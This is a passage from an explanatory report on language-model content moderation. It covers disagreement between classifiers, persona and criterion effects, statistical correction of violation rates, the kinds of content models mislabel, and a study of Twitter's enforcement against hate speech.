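| Hostile, about Christians | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Google's Perspective) | 0.970 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Hostile, about Asian people | 0.627 (Google's Perspective) | 0.999 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.000 (GPT-4o) | 0.957 (Mistral's moderation service) |

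These gaps exaggerate how often the systems would give different labels, because each system uses its own scale. OpenAI's service appears to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so both flag a sentence that scores 0.417 on OpenAI's scale and 0.943 on Mistral's.

The positive sentences are better evidence of real disagreement. When a sentence said that all members of a group are great people but named the group with an anti-Black slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.855 and 0.998. OpenAI's service scored such sentences between 0.018 and 0.142, far below its threshold. The two systems differ on whether a slur is hate speech regardless of the rest of the sentence. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so each used its own. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and real posts are more varied than these templates.

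Written rules reduce such differences but don't remove them. On Bluesky posts, two models with the same policy cited different parts of it to justify opposite labels. Choosing a model built for moderation doesn't solve the problem either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, found large differences both among general models and among moderation models. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the general models, while Gemma 2 was one of the weakest systems in the audit.

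A system can also change while its name stays the same. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of text since 2017, and many researchers came to treat its scores as a standard measure. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering each version. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although their outputs were the same.

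Soon nobody will be able to repeat such a check, because Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that later researchers can still compare results against them.

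OpenAI's moderation service could cause the same problem, because its model name always refers to the latest version. A researcher who downloads a model can keep one version indefinitely, but also has to keep the exact prompt, because the prompt now contains the definition of a violation.

### Assigning a persona

Moderation prompts often give the model a role, such as "content safety analyst". In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) used political roles to test how much a role can affect a model's labels. They started with 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Six models took a 62-question political test as each persona, and the researchers chose the 400 personas with the most extreme results for each model. Each model then labelled the same content as each of its chosen personas.

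Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy for most models. Llama 3.1 70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one. The main exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model labelling memes, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The labels changed more than the accuracy figures suggest. The table shows agreement (kappa) between personas in the same political group and in different groups. The general set contains 10,000 texts, some of them hate speech. The political set contains 688 hateful posts about groups such as liberals and Republicans.

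| Model | General, same group | General, different groups | Political, same group | Political, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

Agreement within groups is a useful baseline because it already includes differences between individual personas. On general hate speech, a persona's politics adds little to those differences. On political posts it adds much more, especially for the largest model. Llama 3.1 70B missed more of the hateful posts about its assigned opponents. In left-wing roles, it flagged 70% of the hateful posts about liberals and 56% of those about Republicans. In right-wing roles, it flagged 51% and 68%, respectively.

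Civelli and colleagues also report that, for this model, at least one persona disagreed with the rest on 42% of the general texts and 96% of the political posts. With 400 personas, this would happen often even if each persona rarely gave an unusual label. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, a third of the texts would have at least one persona that disagreed.

A platform is unlikely to give its moderation model an extreme political identity, so these results are closer to a worst case than to normal use. But they show that checking overall accuracy isn't enough to test a role description. A platform should also compare the labels from before and after it changes the description, by subject and target.

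Information about the speaker can change the label too. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added direct or indirect signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, and some hate speech labels flipped, though less often in larger models. A flip can be correct, because some policies let members of a group reclaim a slur that outsiders may not use. Where the policy makes no such distinction, the label should stay the same.

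### Changing the criterion

A model can give very stable labels simply because it ignores the rule in its prompt and reacts to whatever looks harmful. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, a September 2026 study by Danting Zhang, Bei Peng and Robert Loftin, tests for this with three separate criteria:

- Wording: the text contains offensive or other sensitive expressions that are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
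- Intent: the author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Instructions: the text itself gives usable guidance for causing harm. Merely asking for guidance doesn't count.

Existing datasets usually mix these into one "unsafe" label. To separate them, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without showing it the criteria. The features were sensitive wording, a harmful subject, the author's support for the harm, step-by-step methods, vivid detail, and the author's distance from the harm, as in criticism or neutral reporting. Fixed rules turned the scores into labels:

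| Criterion | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Wording | Sensitive wording is above 2 |
| Intent | Harmful subject and support are both above 3, and support exceeds distance by more than 2 |
| Instructions | Harmful subject is above 3, and either methods or vivid detail is above 4 |

The caption on the woman's video might score 6 for wording, 7 for harmful subject, 0 for support, 0 for methods, 3 for vivid detail and 9 for distance. It would be unsafe under the wording criterion and safe under the other two.

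The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, giving them one criterion at a time. The texts came from four datasets: online comments (Civil Comments), social media posts (X-Sensitive), OpenAI's moderation dataset, and conversations with chatbots (Toxic-Chat).

Checking each criterion separately can hide a model's failure to tell them apart. In this small invented example, each pair of labels gives intent first and instructions second:

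| Text | Correct labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to hurt him." | Unsafe, safe | Unsafe, unsafe |
| A neutral step-by-step guide to fraud | Safe, unsafe | Unsafe, unsafe |
| A news report about a robbery | Safe, safe | Safe, safe |

The model labels two of the three texts correctly under each criterion, but it gets both labels right only for the news report. It never gives different labels when the criteria call for them. Zhang and colleagues therefore count how often a model gets both labels right, and they report results separately for texts whose correct labels differ and texts whose correct labels match.

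The models did worst at separating intent from instructions. The table compares their accuracy on Toxic-Chat's original mixed labels with the share of pairs they got right when intent and instructions required different labels.

| Model | Toxic-Chat, original labels | Pairs: Civil Comments | Pairs: X-Sensitive | Pairs: OpenAI's dataset | Pairs: Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
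| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Tossing a coin for each label would get 25% of these pairs right. All four models did worse than that on Toxic-Chat, which suggests that they tend to give both criteria the same label. For example, when a user asked how to kill someone and get away with it, Llama labelled the question unsafe under the instructions criterion, although it contains no instructions. A platform may well want to block the question, but it needs a different rule to do so.

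The models also over-reacted to wording. On Civil Comments, they caught between 83% and 94% of the texts that broke the wording rule, but flagged so many others that their accuracy was only 57% to 63%. A typical mistake was flagging a film review for a single mild swear word. On the same dataset, however, the models often missed harmful intent. Gemini caught only 25% of the texts with harmful intent and GPT-5.2 caught 33%, although both were over 90% accurate because such texts were rare.

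The study's main weakness is that its reference labels were derived from a model's scores. To check them, five people labelled 200 texts, and the majority label matched the derived label on 82% of texts for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. If the errors in the derived labels were independent, a perfect model would still match about 82% of the pairs for intent and instructions. Labelling errors of that size can't explain scores between 6% and 17%. Changing the cut-offs in the rules didn't remove the problem.

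Even so, some of the derived labels are doubtful. One text marked as having harmful intent complains that Somali immigrants in Canada are poor and often criminal, and asks why the country would want more of them. The text is hostile, but it doesn't urge anyone to harm them, and the models were asked about encouraging harmful behaviour, so "safe" would be a defensible answer. The instructions rule also counts vivid detail, so it could label a survivor's account of an assault as instructions for committing one. The human check suggests that such cases were rare, but it deliberately included many texts on which intent and instructions differ, so it supports the finding about pairs better than it supports the low figures for intent.

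### What labelling errors do to comparisons

Mistakes in individual labels carry over into any statistic calculated from those labels. Suppose 10% of the posts in one forum and 5% in another break the rules, and in both forums a model catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones. It then flags 12.5% of all posts in the first forum and 8.75% in the second, so the measured gap is 3.75 percentage points instead of 5.

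If a model's error rates differ between groups, it can show a difference in rule-breaking where none exists. Suppose 5% of posts break the rules in each of two forums, and the model catches 80% of them in both. But it wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts in one forum and 4% in the other, perhaps because it misreads a dialect. It then flags about 5% of all posts in the first forum and 8% in the second. Labelling more posts would only make this false difference look more certain.

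A small set of human labels can be more useful than a large set from a model. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone led to a false discovery in about 10% of cases where there was no real effect. Combining human and model labels without correction raised that rate to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought false discoveries down to the intended level, but they also raised, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects that the tests missed.

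### Correcting an estimated violation rate

Pinterest's equation for measured prevalence can also be written with specificity, the share of permitted posts that the model correctly leaves alone. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate

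and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening.

Model B from the earlier example flagged 33 of 1,000 posts, or 3.3%. It caught 18 of 27 violations, a recall of 0.667, and left 958 of 973 permitted posts alone, a specificity of 0.985. Without rounding the specificity, the formula gives

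(0.0330 − 0.0154) / (0.6667 − 0.0154) = 0.027

or 2.7%, the share that people found. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same 1,000 posts.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. For Model B, this interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.1%, even if the model labels an unlimited number of posts. The 1,000 human labels alone, treated as an ordinary random sample, give a narrower interval of about 1.9% to 3.9%. The correction is therefore most useful when a platform can reuse the same error rates in later months without paying for new human labels.

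A different estimator, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), starts with the violation rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the model flags content in the full data than in the sample. This can reduce the uncertainty, but Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the sample doesn't resemble the content the platform wants to measure. Their correction allows the share of violations to differ between the sample and that content, as long as the model's recall and specificity stay the same.

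### When the correction fails

The formula is unstable when recall and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. With a recall of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 2 percentage points. If they add up to exactly 1, the model flags the same share of violating posts as of permitted posts, so its labels give no information about the true rate.

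The estimate can also be negative if the model flags fewer posts than its estimated false positive rate alone would produce, often because the specificity estimate comes from too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. Researchers sometimes replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but a zero obtained this way doesn't mean there are no violations.

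A model with low recall may flag nothing even when violations are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a judge that checked customer-facing agents and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A moderation model that catches one violation in five has about a 5% chance of missing every violation in a set of 13. A report of zero violations from such a model is weak evidence about the true rate.

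The hardest failure to notice is a change in the error rates. Suppose 2.7% of posts still break the rules, but a new slang term lowers Model B's specificity from 0.985 to 0.975. The model then flags about 4.2% of posts. A platform that still uses the old specificity would calculate that about 4.1% of posts break the rules and wrongly report that violations had risen by roughly half.

Dobi and colleagues explain that when the measured rate rises suddenly, Pinterest staff have the model label the same items again and send the flagged items that most affect the estimate to experts. If the experts find that labelling errors caused the rise, Pinterest measures the error rates again and corrects the affected days. Otherwise it usually reports the uncorrected figure, and it applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. Model B would be well past that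 threshold, since it wrongly flags 1.5% of permitted posts and flags 3.3% of all posts.

Comparisons between two groups need particular care because each group's corrected rate has its own uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, correction reduced a difference of 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so either group could have had the higher rate.

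### When one model's labels train the next

Training a second model on the first one's labels can remove some errors and strengthen others. Suppose the first model labels ordinary permitted posts correctly 80% of the time and errs at random on the rest. A second model that learns the most common label for such posts could get nearly all of them right. But if the first model labels 80% of posts like the woman's video "violating", the second may learn to flag all of them.

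Testing the second model on the first one's labels would hide this. On posts that quote abuse to condemn it, the second model would agree with 80% of the labels and be wrong every time. Pinterest's method for measuring experiments has a similar weakness. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes how the company uses labelled content to work out the violation rate for each range of another model's scores, then estimates the rate in an experiment from the scores alone. These estimates closely matched the reference estimates, but where a language model supplied the reference labels, the match doesn't show that those labels were right.

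Developers used Perspective to filter toxic text out of the training data for language models, and researchers used it to label toxicity datasets. They then used it to grade models trained on the filtered text or the labels. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, a model could learn little of that dialect and still receive a good toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues therefore argue that the tool that grades a model should be independent of the one that filtered or labelled its training data.

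Human experts can provide that independence for a moderation model. If they labelled 200 posts that quote abuse to condemn it, the second model's mistake would be obvious because it would flag all 200.

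## Which content does automated moderation get wrong?

A moderation model's mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of content, which an average score can hide. Röttger and other researchers published HateCheck in 2021 to find these weak spots. It contains 3,728 short English sentences in 29 sets, and each set tests one ability, such as recognising that a sentence quotes an insult. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, HateCheck showed that the models of the time struggled with reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse, and worked less well for some targeted groups, such as women and immigrants.

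Current models do far better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it in September 2026 on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy between 95% and 97%, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences labelled correctly and the share of harmless sentences labelled correctly. But the test sentences are short and artificial, and they have been public for five years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

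### Quotation, reporting and replies to abuse

Someone who quotes an insult to condemn it uses the same words as the person who meant it. A model that gives more weight to those words than to the sentence around them will flag both, and it might flag the caption on the woman's video for the same reason.

Models are now much less likely to wrongly flag sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three older models, Llama 3, Flan-T5 and Mistral, wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of such sentences in HateCheck. In 2026, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 such sentences, or 16%, and it is the only model for which Wang and Song describe this weakness. The two studies used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

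MiniMax often flagged a sentence for repeating a derogatory phrase even when its rationale identified the phrase as a quotation. The model gave that fact too little weight. A written exception for quotations might correct this, though models also have trouble applying exceptions.

Some platforms still use older systems, such as AutoMod, the machine-learning filter for live chat on the streaming service Twitch. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense, so the researchers had GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering messages around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these messages at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. The sample of phrases is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a filter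 that took context into account would have allowed most of the messages.

### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

A slur can be an insult or a friendly greeting depending on who is speaking, and the text of a post often doesn't show who that is. *Policy Over Purpose*, the audit of reclaimed slurs, used 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs (one racist, one homophobic and one sexist). At least five members of the targeted community labelled each post, assuming that the writer also belonged to the community.

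No model agreed well with them. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was highest for the sexist slur and negative for nearly every model on the racist slur. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when their prompts defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

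These models mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 HateCheck results suggest that newer ones do better but haven't solved the problem. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of its 13 mistakes on sentences about Black people. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

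Several studies in 2019, including one by Thomas Davidson and two colleagues, found that classifiers also flagged African American English too often. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, trace the problem to the training labels. If labellers mark ordinary phrases in a dialect as offensive, a classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. Iftimie and Zinn tested simple corrections, and how well these worked depended heavily on how researchers had put the training data together.

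There is less evidence about how current models handle dialect. HateCheck doesn't test this, because its templates vary the group a sentence is about, not the writer's dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. These models matched people's preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English, and they often scored the African American Language texts lower. A company that uses such a model to moderate chatbot replies could inherit the bias. The risk is less direct for a judge that scores rationales, since the rationale is usually in standard English even when the post isn't.

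### Hostility without hostile words

A model that relies on rude words to detect abuse misses posts that attack a group without using any. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives the example of a remark that a woman who was promoted quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses". To see the insult, a reader has to know the stereotype that it hints at. Such a model also wrongly flags harmless posts that contain swearing, such as a comment in the same study that is full of swear words but praises a video game player.

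Shukla and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through Twitch's AutoMod on private channels. It caught 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6% and 7% in the two datasets that focus on implicit hate. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them. General language models given Twitch's guidelines in their prompts did better than AutoMod on the same kind of test.

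In memes, too, a rude tone and hostile content don't always occur together. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes separately for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (such as prejudice or violent speech against a group). About 37% of the memes were intolerant, and roughly one in six of those was polite. Of the rude memes, 30% were not intolerant.

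Current models miss some open hostility because they misjudge its target. Wang and Song tested models on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence named. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. MiniMax missed only two. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. For 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women, its rationales either called the hostility personal or denied that it targeted a group, but mentioned protected status when the same sentence named another group. Such rationales would mislead a reviewer who relied on them.

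All four models also made the opposite mistake of labeling content hateful when it wasn't. They agreed on 26 wrong labels, though about three would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these cases, they labeled abuse hateful although it targeted an individual or an unprotected group, as in "She should be killed." HateCheck doesn't count such abuse as hate speech, though a platform would probably remove it under another rule. A vote among the four models wouldn't have corrected any of these labels.

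### Irony and local reference

Irony reverses the literal meaning of a sentence, and a reader often needs outside knowledge to notice it. Under a news report about an arson attack on a refugee hostel, the comment "What a warm welcome" could mock either the refugees or the attackers. The writer's other posts might show which was meant, but a model that receives only the comment has to guess.

Most of the evidence on irony comes from older models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, reports that GPT-4-generation models scored an F1 of around 0.70 on implicit hate in languages like Bangla, and did worst with sarcasm, irony and emoji. The researchers preferred BanglaBERT, a much smaller model trained on Bangla text.

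A test on film reviews suggests that current models notice sarcasm. People had edited negative reviews just enough to make them positive. All four models in Wang and Song's study labelled 83 of the edited reviews (6.8%) as negative, and their rationales cited leftover sarcasm or negativity. The models' answer may be more accurate than the positive label in these cases. However, film reviews contain everything a reader needs to understand them, so the test provides little evidence about posts that depend on a local event or an earlier conversation.

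Shukla and colleagues tried to test whether the surrounding conversation affects AutoMod's decisions. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that AutoMod ignores the conversation. But the harmless messages were not replies to the hateful ones, so even a careful human reader would have had no reason to change a decision. A better test would keep a message the same and change the message it replies to.

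### Meaning that needs both image and text

A meme can be hateful even when its picture and its words are each harmless on their own. "They're back" is innocent above a photo of swallows, but hostile above a photo of a family outside a mosque. In 2020, researchers at Facebook released Hateful Memes, a set of about 10,000 memes. It includes many such cases so that models can't succeed by using only the image or only the text.

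Small models that anyone can download tend to miss hateful memes more often than they wrongly flag harmless ones. After training on the dataset's original labels, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 had a miss rate 74 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongful flags. When Herrmann and colleagues trained it on their separate labels for tone and content instead, the gap fell to 42 points. Qwen2.5-VL's gap fell from 54 points to 28.

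Much larger models also had trouble with memes in spring 2026. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four of them on 354 memes. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study's second measure, AUROC, should equal balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 58.4% |
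| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 52.0% |

The low scores come partly from a vague prompt, not only from a failure to combine pictures with words. The prompt defined harmful content as anything that causes or could cause harm, including content potentially related to COVID-19. Two careful people could apply that definition very differently. Newer models, or the same models with a proper moderation policy, might do much better.

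Memes that need both their text and image to be understood may also be less common than the early research suggests. For a new dataset of 9,895 memes, the same researchers had GPT-5.5 identify the detail that decided each label. It was in the text for 76% of the memes, in the image for 19%, and in both for 5%. But they kept only memes that other models labelled with high confidence, which may have removed many of the hardest combinations of text and image.

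### New events and changed rules

A model's training data ends on some date, so the model may misjudge posts about later events. If a massacre happens in a town after that date, the model may mistake a post praising "what they did" there for a harmless one, and residents' grief for a threat. If the platform uses a language model, staff can add background about the event to the prompt the same day, but this helps only if the model uses it.

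Changing a model's instructions doesn't always have the intended effect. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. The models mistook hostility towards women for personal hostility, so stating that sex is protected didn't help much.

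The same definition doesn't list immigrants. With it, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and its output gave that omission as the reason. HateCheck counts these as errors, but they are arguably defensible because Hy4 was following the definition it was given. A platform that shortens its list of protected groups could accidentally leave some people unprotected.

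Some moderation models can't use a new rule. *Policy Over Purpose* tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which rely on built-in categories, so the researchers could not change how these models treated reclaimed slurs. It also tested ShieldGemma, a Google model that reads a rule as text. When the researchers added that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The paper describes this as a uniform shift that didn't help the model tell the two apart, although the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it helped slightly. The lower scores also increase the risk of missing real attacks.

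People who want to post banned content learn what a system catches and disguise their posts, so a model's accuracy tends to fall after its release. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, warned the Oversight Board in October 2026 that a model that lacks context can classify disguised content as harmless.

This decay can look like an improvement in users' behaviour. If a platform has 10,000 violating posts a day and the model's recall falls from 90% to 70%, the platform removes 2,000 fewer of them. Appeals won't reveal the problem, because nobody appeals when a violating post stays up. An old test set would keep giving the same score, so the platform has to keep drawing fresh random samples for people to label. These should include subjects on which the model has recently been flagging less.

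### Eight languages on one day

Most of the tests so far use English, and many use artificial sentences. A 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues uses ordinary posts in several languages. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. They drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), 540,000 in total. In each group, 30,000 tweets were a random sample. For the other 15,000, tweets with more likes, replies and shares were more likely to be selected.

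Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the tweet got the label that most of them chose. The study's first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. Agreement between annotators was moderate overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. The table compares the random samples for the eight languages. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of tweets that are hateful.

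| Language | Hateful tweets | Annotators' agreement (kappa) | Best classifier's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Perspective, Google's toxicity service, was the best classifier in all eight languages. It did worst in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, for which developers generally have less training data. English has the most data but still scored below French, Spanish and Portuguese, so lack of data can't be the whole explanation. The Turkish annotators agreed with each other most and the Spanish ones least, so unclear labels don't explain the gap either. Kappa, the measure of agreement, covers all three labels here,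 so it also reflects how well annotators separate offensive from neutral tweets. The random samples contain between 32 and 181 hateful tweets per language, so small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which came out three years after the tweets. It found many of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it defined hate to include subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the human annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. GPT-5.1 may therefore have correctly followed a broader rule than the one used for the reference labels.

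### Why rare violations cause so many false alarms

Imagine a platform with one million posts a day, 1% of which break the rules. Its model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts. It therefore flags

10,000 × 90% = 9,000 violating posts

990,000 × 1% = 9,900 innocent posts

The model labels about 99% of posts correctly, but more than half of the posts it flags are innocent. A 1% error rate produces this many wrong flags because permitted posts outnumber violating ones 99 to 1. At the 0.29% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech, the same model would flag about 2,600 violating posts and nearly 10,000 innocent ones, so four in five flags would be wrong.

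The platform can change the balance by moving the threshold. The first and last rows below are invented, but show a typical pattern:

| Threshold | Violating, flagged | Violating, missed | Innocent, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (97% recall, 5% of permitted posts flagged) | 9,700 | 300 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Middle (90% recall, 1% flagged) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| High (60% recall, 0.1% flagged) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 86% |

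Raising the threshold from middle to high wrongly flags 8,910 fewer permitted posts but leaves up another 3,000 violating ones. A high threshold mainly harms the people those violating posts attack, while a low one mainly harms users whose permitted posts are removed. If people check each flag before the platform acts, the low threshold costs the platform money instead. A reviewer who reads 100 posts an hour can check 800 in an eight-hour day, so the platform would need 74 reviewers for the low threshold and 24 for the middle one.

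Moderation errors affect some users more than others. A model that wrongly flags 1% of all permitted posts might flag 16% of those that quote abuse, which is the share of such sentences in HateCheck that MiniMax flagged. Someone often targeted with slurs can then suffer from both kinds of error, because attacks on her stay up and her posts reporting them come down. Moving the threshold reduces one of these harms and increases the other. To reduce both, the platform needs a model that better separates the two kinds of post, or a person who reads them.

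A model's confidence doesn't always show which posts need human review. In Wang and Song's test, 84% of MiniMax's mistakes had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so a platform that sent only low-confidence posts to reviewers would have missed most of these mistakes. Confidence predicted errors much better for GLM and DeepSeek.

### What Twitter removed, and what people and models could do together

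In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues checked which were still online. In the random samples for the eight languages, 20.4% of hateful tweets were gone, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. The 20.4% overstates Twitter's enforcement because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, removed only 8.6% of hateful tweets.

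Severity made no detectable difference. Of the 60 violent hateful tweets, 12 (20%) had disappeared. After allowing for features of the tweet and its author, the researchers found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely, but they found no clear difference between hate speech and neutral tweets. Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so the results cover two managements. The researchers attribute the results mainly to the earlier management, partly because even explicit calls for violence were still online at the end of its last month.

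Fully automatic moderation would not have done better, because no classifier was reliable enough. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive without attacking a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

Ranking worked better. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. For a million tweets, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to find roughly 1,450 hateful ones, or about 22 tweets for each hateful one. That is far too inaccurate for automatic removal, but reviewers would have much less to read than if they checked every tweet.

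The researchers simulated such a system, in which a classifier ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares), and three people review each of the top ones. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, it would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. German would need roughly 1,000 moderators for a large reduction, and Arabic at least ten times as many. The cost of preventing 80% of engagement compares with the maximum legal fines as follows:

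| Content | Yearly cost of an 80% reduction | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| All English tweets | 1.3% of Twitter's revenue | 10% of revenue (United Kingdom) |
| All German tweets | About $21 million | €50 million (German law at the time) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | 10% of revenue (United Kingdom) |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their estimate cautiously budgets for three fairly slow reviewers per tweet, but they optimistically assume that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, even though the study's own annotators agreed only moderately. They also use engagement in a tweet's first ten minutes both to choose tweets for review and to measure how much engagement the review would prevent. Review can't prevent engagement that has already happened, so the estimate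 holds only if early engagement is a good guide to later engagement.

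## What happened when platforms handed decisions to models?

In the system that Tonneau and colleagues simulated, software chose which tweets to review and people decided what to do with them. Meta is now moving many such decisions from people to language models. The company says its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, while some of its employees say the models often remove posts that should have stayed up. Neither has published data that would let outsiders check these claims.

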